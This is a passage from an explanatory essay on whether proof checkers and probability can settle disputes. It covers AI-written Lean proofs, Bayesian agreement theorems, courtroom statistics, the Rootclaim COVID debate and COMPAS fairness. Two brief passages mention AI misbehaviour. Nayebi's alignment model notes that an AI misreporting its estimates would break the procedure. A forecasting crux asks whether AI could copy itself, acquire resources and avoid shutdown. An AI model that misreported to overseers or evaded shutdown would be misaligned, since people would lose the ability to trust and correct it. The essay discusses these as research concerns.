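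Mathematicians still have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. In August 2026 de Moura published a post-mortem on a bug that could make it accept an invalid proof. A month later the security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), showed a bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug its developers have since fixed. Such bugs are a smaller worry than tired referees, because the kernel is one short program that many people can inspect, and a cautious reader can run the proof through a second checker that someone else wrote.

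### Twenty work-years, then eleven days

Formal proofs were rare for a long time because they took so much labour to write. In 2026 AI systems took over most of that work. The best-known example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in about a year with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Mathematicians have accepted the repaired proof since 1995.

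*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced the first complete formal proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The work took far less time than Hales's project, but line counts exaggerate the gain because AI-written proofs tend to be bloated. In another project that Hales describes, pruning cut about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

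No one seriously doubted Wiles's theorem, so this tested the method more than the result. The classification of finite simple groups was a harder case. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups don't break down into smaller factors, and the classification lists all the finite ones, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. They declared it finished in 1983, but one gap remained until 2004, when two of them filled it in more than 1,200 pages.

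On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, known as the Enormous Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 24 days, used dozens of AI agents under human direction, and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the mistakes found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but the formal proof had to depart notably from the published record in 34 places. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a claim in a 1986 proof by John Walter. The claim fails for one group with 58,800 elements. Axiom's team repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, using a new theorem. Cook's *The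 Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

For forty years, experts had agreed on a correct conclusion partly because of an incorrect argument. Leibniz took agreement among careful readers as the mark of a real proof, but such readers had missed this error, which was found because the proof assistant's kernel had to check every step.

But the parties to a dispute can no longer easily run the check themselves. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a community effort to formalize the theorem, to look at its proof. His own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

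### Whether the statement means what people think

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the example above, replacing "Greek" with "Martian" throughout would not change the result of the check.

Buzzard gives a more realistic example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He writes a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic's version, quoted in Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), avoids the mistake by requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero.

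A mistake that makes a formal statement false does little damage, because the statement can't then be proved. The dangerous mistakes make it weaker than the author meant, and so easier to prove. A mathematician who knows Lean can rule this out for Fermat's theorem in a minute. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read because, according to Xena, its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them carefully, and he considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the statement false. It is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too loose, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

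Sometimes the theorem stated in the code differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which around 45 percent came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who learned only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

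OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, also from October, shows how much expertise the comparison can take. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that its quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI sent the proof, unasked, to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians under the Nobel laureate David Gross. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the harder question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

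Here people found the correct answer in two stages. A program did the first, and a committee of experts did the second, which took about a month. The second stage also depends on informal judgment, because no one has formally written down what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, so a program cannot check the Lean version against it.

### Who deserves the credit

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work by other people on which its construction rests. The kernel cannot check this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas in it.

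A more bitter dispute followed OpenAI's announcement in September of a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. In Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, Buckmaster says that when he asked OpenAI about this, employees told him the model had not looked up user data, but he got no answer about whether OpenAI had trained it on the pair's sessions. He said he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work while producing the proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific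 credit". Settling credit would require records of how OpenAI trained and ran the model, which the company holds.

### The abc conjecture

Both of those disputes began after a proof had passed the checker. The longest-running dispute over a proof in recent mathematics involves one that has not passed a checker. It concerns the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each used once, is usually larger than c. For 7 + 8 = 15, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the product is 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture states that for any power greater than 1, however close to 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

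In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his own framework, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The papers were long, full of new terms, and dependent on a large body of his earlier work. Many outside experts couldn't tell which steps they needed to check. Project LANA (2026), an international team trying to formalize the theory, describes what followed.

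The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then published a report locating a serious defect near the end, where the third paper passes from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Very roughly, the argument there obtains an inequality by measuring something in two settings and comparing the results. The comparison requires knowing how the two scales correspond, as with one ruler in inches and another in centimetres. Scholze and Stix argued that once the scales correspond consistently, the inequality has no useful content, and they did not think a small correction could fix this. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory illegitimately by treating as identical various objects that he had deliberately kept distinct.

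A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but this changed few minds. Critics said the published version still had the gap, and supporters said the critics still misunderstood the theory. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential flaw in the theory.

Formalization looked like a way to settle the dispute, and both sides had reason to want it. Mochizuki (2025) called it an "important goal". LANA's five core members include Hoshi and leading Lean specialists from outside Kyoto. They met repeatedly from February 2025 and kept running into the same obstacle, which they called the "wall". By February 2026 they had reduced it to the precise question of whether a certain correspondence between two structures is the identity, meaning that it matches each thing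 with itself, allowing for ambiguities that the theory permits. They found no complete proof in the papers that it is. LANA regards its concern as close to Scholze and Stix's but different in essential respects.

One member, Adam Topaz, then wrote the logic leading up to the wall as Lean code, and Mochizuki's group replied with code meant to complete it. That code still contained many "black boxes", parts that it assumed without proof, so the team couldn't get past the wall. In July 2026, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) confirmed that the team was suspending judgment because it could not tell whether the proof has a real gap or its members had failed to understand something. The team appears not to have announced a verdict since.

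If Mochizuki's side could complete a formal proof in Lean, the argument over correctness should end quickly. The abc conjecture is short and uses only elementary terms, so unlike the classification, it would be easy to compare with its formal version. His critics can't settle the matter as decisively, because the lack of a formal proof after years of trying doesn't show that none exists. They could try to prove in Lean that the disputed step is false, but they would first have to write the step down. Mochizuki could then answer, as he did in 2018, that what they had written was not his theory.

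## Can probability settle disputes about facts?

Mochizuki and his critics disagree about whether a conclusion follows. Many other disputes are about facts that no proof can establish, such as who committed a robbery or where a virus came from. Leibniz expected that people would calculate probabilities in such cases, but he left no rule for doing it. The rule people use now goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, an English minister, which a friend published in 1763, after Bayes's death.

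### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule gives the change in a person's confidence in a claim when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose two dealers disagree about whether a painting is genuine. One puts the odds at 1 to 4, the other at 1 to 1,000. A laboratory then finds a pigment that occurs in 60 percent of the painter's known works and 20 percent of forgeries. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the first dealer moves to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. The second moves to 3 to 1,000 and still thinks the painting is a fake.

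With ten independent pieces of evidence that each favour the claim 3 to 1, the combined ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. The first dealer ends at about 14,800 to 1 in favour and the second at 59 to 1. Their odds still differ by a factor of 250, as they did at the start, but both are now nearly certain that the painting is genuine. Enough good evidence can bring people to agree even if they start with very different odds.

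"Independent" here means that if you already knew whether the painting was genuine, seeing one piece of evidence would not help you predict the others. Suppose the evidence is ten newspaper articles repeating the same laboratory report, instead of ten tests. The first article multiplies the odds by 3. The other nine would have appeared whether or not the painting was genuine, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

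Real evidence usually falls between these cases. Ten laboratories might run separate tests but compare their results with the same faulty reference sample. Combining the results correctly requires knowing how probable each one is given the claim and all the earlier results, and people seldom have data on that. Two people can therefore accept Bayes' rule and every item of evidence and still get totals that differ by a factor of almost 20,000.

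### Agreeing to disagree

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same claim. The conditions are these:

- They have a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities before either sees any separate evidence.
- Each of them updates by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

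Their probabilities must then be equal, even if they rest on different evidence that neither has shown the other.

An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows why the last condition is so hard to meet. A box holds a card numbered 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is greater than 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The card is 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3.

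Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. But the numbers are not common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the card is 3, in which case Alice would think that it might be 4 and that Bob might be certain of the claim. Suppose Bob now announces 1/3. It becomes common knowledge that the card is not 4. If the card were 3, Alice would now know that and drop to zero. She announces 1/2 again, so Bob rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 himself. They now agree, though neither has said what they had learned about the card.

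The proof starts with the possibilities left open by what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's private information divides these possibilities into groups, and since her probability for the claim is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The claim's probability over all the possibilities is an average of her probabilities in the groups, so it equals her probability. The same argument shows that it also equals Bob's. Since they have the same prior, this overall probability is the same for both, so Alice's and Bob's probabilities must be equal.

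In the example, Alice and Bob agree on 1/2 although the claim is true. The theorem is about whether the parties agree, not whether they are correct. One open question listed in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is when the estimate that people agree on is also approximately correct.

Two people with a common prior can come close to agreement without the conversation taking too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved this in *The Complexity of Agreement*, though he had expected the opposite. To come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within 0.1 with 90 percent probability would therefore take at most about a thousand messages, times some constant. The bound does not depend on how much either person knows, and each message needs only two bits. But Aaronson's method for people with limited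 computing power takes a number of computational steps that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is not practical.

Aaronson also points out how strange such a conversation would be. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. If they met Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average, which hardly anyone expects of an opponent.

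### Where do priors come from?

Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes the economist Stephen Morris, who treats the theorem as an argument against common priors. Morris argues that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that rules this out must be wrong. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), he also asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities.

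Defenders of common priors reply that a difference in priors needs a cause. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson asks what made two people's priors differ. If it was their schooling, they had the same prior before school, and what they learned there counts as evidence. Tracing the difference back far enough leaves only their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would not have held with different genes.

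This is a good reason to be less confident in one's own prior, but it does not supply a shared one. The two dealers could both accept it and still have no way to calculate the proper starting odds for the painting. Lederman adds that a common prior wouldn't be enough, because Aumann's proof also assumes that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which people have the same prior, know each other's probabilities, and still disagree because one of these further assumptions fails. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

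### Agreement between people and AI systems

Aran Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies this theory to getting AI systems to act as people want. In his model, a group of N people and AI systems must agree on M objectives, such as how helpful or harmful an action is. For each objective, every two members' estimates must be within ε of each other with high probability. Members need not start with a common prior. They exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with one, adopt it, and then continue as in Aaronson's procedure.

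The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that in the worst case this requires at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication, however intelligent the participants are. The amount of communication therefore grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M, and to the square of the number of participants, N. For a broad class of procedures, it also grows with the number of possible situations, which can be astronomically large. Nayebi concludes that developers cannot encode all human values, and that they should choose a small set of objectives and concentrate oversight where mistakes would be most dangerous.

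The results look much worse for participants with limited computing power. Even for two participants with a common prior, a single objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. That number is only an upper bound for this procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps. But he proves that sampling procedures like this one can take exponentially long when the participants differ over a very rare event.

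Nayebi presents the model as a best case because the participants cooperate and report their estimates honestly. An AI system that misreported its estimates would break the procedure, and such misreporting is a main worry for people who supervise AI. The participants could also agree on something false, as in Aumann's theorem.

### Calculation in court

Courts can't wait for the parties to agree, and lawyers have sometimes asked jurors to decide by calculating probabilities. In 1964 a woman robbed an elderly shopper in a Los Angeles alley. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail, who left in a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Janet and Malcolm Collins roughly fitted the description. At their trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that you find the chance of several independent events all happening by multiplying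 their probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested six probabilities, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for the probabilities he gave to the couple's characteristics, and the characteristics were not independent, since most men with beards also have moustaches. Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a random couple fitted the description, but he treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court calculated that if 12 million couples could have been in the area, the chance that at least one other couple also fitted the description was over 40 percent.

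Defenders of Bayesian evidence can accept all of this, because Bayes' rule exposes the same mistake. A juror who considered each of 12 million couples equally likely to be guilty would start at odds of about 1 to 12 million. Multiplying those odds by 12 million gives even odds, far from enough to convict.

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed that experts show jurors how a statistic should change their own estimate of guilt. Suppose a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's and would match 1 person in 1,000. A juror who had thought guilt 25 percent likely should now think it 99.7 percent likely. Laurence Tribe of Harvard Law School criticized the proposal the next year in *Trial by Mathematics*. He argued that exact numbers would lead jurors to neglect considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the possibility that someone had framed the defendant.

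A Bayesian would respond by including the possibility that someone planted the print in the calculation. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone planted an innocent defendant's print on the weapon, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1 percent is a guess, and the result now depends more on that guess than on the measured frequency of the print.

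Tribe also thought that asking jurors for an initial probability of guilt would undermine the presumption of innocence. Defenders of using probability at trial can answer that jurors may start by treating the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime. Tribe's other main worry was about putting a number on reasonable doubt, because a court that convicts at 95 percent openly accepts some rate of wrongful convictions. Defenders reply that courts already convict innocent people, and that keeping quiet about the rate does not reduce it. But Tribe believed that trials also express a community's refusal to punish anyone whose guilt it doubts. That is a claim about the purpose of a verdict, so more accurate calculation would not settle it.

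In the English case *R v Adams*, the defence wanted jurors to use Bayes' rule. The prosecution's case against Denis Adams for a 1991 rape relied on a DNA match, which its expert said would occur by chance in 1 man in 200 million. The victim had failed to pick Adams out of a line-up, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. His lawyers feared that the huge number would make jurors ignore the other evidence, so they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how to combine it all.

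Suppose that 200,000 men could have committed the crime, that the failed identification favours innocence 9 to 1, and that the alibi favours it 2 to 1. The odds of guilt before the DNA evidence are then about 1 to 3.6 million. A match probability of 1 in 200 million raises them to 56 to 1 in favour of guilt. If the match probability is instead 1 in 2 million, which the defence suggested was possible, the odds are nearly 2 to 1 against guilt.

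The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 1996 because the judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use the formula. A second jury, given a questionnaire to guide the calculation, also convicted him, and the court upheld the conviction. It held that jurors should weigh ordinary evidence together by common sense, and that a formula would distract them. The court was right that jurors would choose different numbers for the alibi, but it gave them no other way to compare an alibi with a chance of 1 in 200 million.

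### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, believes that careful people can apply Bayes' rule to almost any factual dispute, and since 2016 he has developed a method for this called Rootclaim. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its published conclusions, with judges to decide the bet if the truth did not otherwise emerge. One conclusion was that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, accepted the bet, staking a large part of his savings.

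Scott Alexander describes the contest in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who has a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. The debate filled about 15 hours of video over three sessions, which covered the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. In each session the debaters argued their case, then took questions from the judges and each other. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin stood in for Wilf in the genetics session.

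In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller. They published long written opinions, with calculations only as a supplement. Alexander compared their numbers with the debaters' and his own, and the table condenses his comparison. Numbers above 1 favour a lab leak and numbers below 1 favour a natural origin. Everyone's starting odds favour a leak because the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory.

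| | Starting odds | First known cases at the market | All other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 | 1/2 | 13 | 533 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Miller | 4.4 | 1/4,000 | about 1/(5 × 10¹⁷) | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for a natural origin |
| Stansifer | 128 | 1/2,000 | 1/83 | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 165 | 1/1,000 | 1/47 | 285 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Alexander | 16 | 1/500 | 1.9 | 17 to 1 for a natural origin |

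The two debaters' results differ by 23 orders of magnitude, but this overstates their disagreement because Miller's numbers were a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Alexander first wrote that Miller was partly trolling, then corrected this to "100% trolling" in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Wilf and Stansifer were both serious, yet their results differ by a factor of about 700,000.

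The market is the most important input. The first officially confirmed cases were among people at the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold live wild animals. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about 1 in 10,000 residents worked at the market. Wilf answered that any outbreak is likely to be noticed at a busy market, so a lab leak had at least a 1 percent chance of first surfacing there. He put the chance of a natural outbreak starting there below 3 percent. On those estimates, the market cases provide almost no evidence for either origin.

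If Wilf had used Stansifer's number for the market and changed nothing else, his result would have been about 2 to 1 for a natural origin. If van Treuren had used Wilf's number, he would have found a lab leak slightly more likely. Much of the remaining gap comes from judgments about the laboratory. For example, nobody had found a suitable parent virus in the laboratory's published records. Van Treuren counted this as 100 to 1 evidence against a leak, while Wilf counted it as only 2 to 1.

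Wilf blamed the defeat on how the judges had handled extreme numbers. He thinks people who give such numbers usually ignore the chance that their reasoning is wrong. A DNA match, for example, might have a one-in-a-billion chance of being a coincidence, but laboratories mix up samples far more often. He had therefore kept his own numbers moderate. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and is found in no other known virus in its family. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the site evolving naturally at one in a million but had used 1 in 20. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complained that when the judges averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones, Miller was bound to win.

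The judges denied that they had decided this way. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before calculating anything, and doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the intuition goes into choosing the inputs. Wilf's general point about extreme numbers is sound, but it doesn't determine how far to reduce any particular number. Alexander accepted the point and still could not tell whether 1 in 10,000 should become 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

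Dependence between pieces of evidence also caused trouble. Miller multiplied some twenty factors, including separate ones for different oddities of the furin cleavage site. Alexander notes that scientists who made one unusual choice in designing the site might well have made another for the same reason, so multiplying the two factors would count one oddity twice.

The debate ended the bet with a binding verdict and persuaded many onlookers. Alexander went from 50 percent to 90 percent confidence in a natural origin. The debate did not persuade Wilf, whose team published a new analysis while it was under way that gave a lab leak an even higher probability. He said nobody could settle the question without going through Rootclaim's derivation and either accepting it or finding the error. He offered a rematch, preferably in writing and with more feedback from the judges along the way, but Miller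 declined.

Alexander suggested a better test of the method, in which Wilf would train five other people to use it and see whether they independently reach the same answers to hard questions. If they did, that would show the results don't depend on Wilf's own judgment, though all five could still be wrong.

### Looking for the crux

The Rootclaim debaters had money at stake and wanted to win. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Half were experts in AI who were concerned about it. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute had found a wide gap between such groups in an earlier tournament.

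The participants read background material, argued with each other and made forecasts over eight weeks. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

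They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

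The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, and their expectations for the next few years differed little. They disagreed more about the longer run and about who carried the burden of proof. Many sceptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, while many of the concerned thought creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. In Bayesian terms, much of this disagreement is about priors.

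The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

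## What can calculation do when the parties disagree about values?

The two groups of forecasters disagreed about what AI will do, so events will eventually show whose estimates were closer. Disputes about values have no such test. Two people can agree on how many crimes long prison sentences prevent and still disagree about whether those sentences are just.

### Facts and values

The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out the difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Logic alone doesn't justify that step. "A higher speed limit would cause 200 more deaths a year" does not imply "we ought not to raise the limit" unless one adds a premise, such as "we ought not to accept 200 deaths for the sake of shorter journeys". A proof checker would accept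 the argument with that premise, but it would also accept an argument for raising the limit from the premise that shorter journeys are worth the deaths.

In the 1940s the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where people hold incompatible views about the facts, from disagreement in attitude, where they want incompatible things. One of his examples is a union and a company arguing about wages. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, and statistics can help with that. But they are in dispute because the union wants higher wages and the company doesn't. The dispute would continue if they agreed on every figure but still wanted different things, and it would end if the company came to favor the raise, even if they still disagreed about the figures. On this view, facts can bring people to agree about values only where their attitudes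 depend on their beliefs.

Many philosophers reply that people can reason about values too, by looking for inconsistencies and by considering consequences. Someone who says that no amount of money is worth a life, but opposes spending more on safer roads, has to give up one of those views, and a computer could in principle find the conflict. A person who supports rent control to help poor tenants has a reason to stop supporting it if it turns out to leave them with fewer homes.

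John Rawls described a more general method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revises either until the two agree. For example, the principle that we should always produce the most happiness seems to permit framing an innocent man to prevent a riot. Most people find that unacceptable, so they change the principle, though a few keep it and change their minds about the case.

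These methods can remove a lot of disagreement, but not necessarily all of it, because two people who start with different judgments can each reach a consistent set of views and still disagree. They are like two Bayesians with different priors, except that there may be no further evidence to bring their views closer.

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, doubted that facts and values separate as cleanly as Stevenson's distinction suggests. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he pointed to words such as "cruel", which both describe and condemn. He also noted that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, but denied that every claim is purely one or the other. If he is right, the inputs to a calculation may contain value judgments even when they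 look like plain data.

### The COMPAS dispute

The program COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe makes it and sells it to courts and other agencies. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used its scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the scores of more than 7,000 Broward defendants with their records over the next two years.

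Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white ones. The mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones, and ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion "unequivocally". The company started from the score instead of the outcome, asking how likely a defendant with a higher score was to reoffend. In ProPublica's own tables, the figure was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones, so the score meant about the same thing for both groups.

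The two sides also argued about statistical methods. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, for example, the reporters defended including people with less than two years of records in one of their analyses. But better methods could not have ended the main dispute, because both sides' central figures were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short identity that holds for any group of people and any tool that labels some of them high risk:

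> FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The terms are:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those who reoffend whom the tool labelled low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk.

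The identity comes from counting people. Of those who reoffend, the tool correctly labels a fraction 1−FNR as high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong high-risk labels per person who reoffends. Multiplying that by p/(1−p), the ratio of people who reoffend to people who don't, gives the number per person who doesn't reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

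Northpointe's defence amounts to saying that PPV is the same in both groups. ProPublica's complaint is that FPR and FNR are not. If PPV and FNR are both equal across groups but p is different, the identity makes FPR different too. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
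| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Because these rates differ, a tool whose high-risk label is correct equally often for both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, unless it makes no false positives.

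Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, of the people who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70 percent reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
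- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing COMPAS with a human official would not avoid the conflict.

A county still has choices. In the example, it could remove high-risk labels at random from people in group A until the false positive rate fell to 17 percent, the rate in group B. The tool would then miss 74 percent of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 40 percent in group B. Or it could make the labels in group B less accurate until both error rates matched those in group A. People labeled high-risk would then have a 60 percent chance of reoffending in group A but only 39 percent in group B, and another 160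 people in group B would wrongly be labeled high-risk.

Both sides' measures have merit. If a label means different things for different groups, judges have a reason to treat people with the same label differently. But a person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a wrong label as a person in group B who will never reoffend, and has done nothing to deserve that. The proofs do not show which problem is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

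The mathematics did settle one question, by showing that even a better-designed tool could not satisfy everybody. It also showed that the parties were judging COMPAS by different standards of fairness, although they had argued as if one set of numbers could show whether it was fair.

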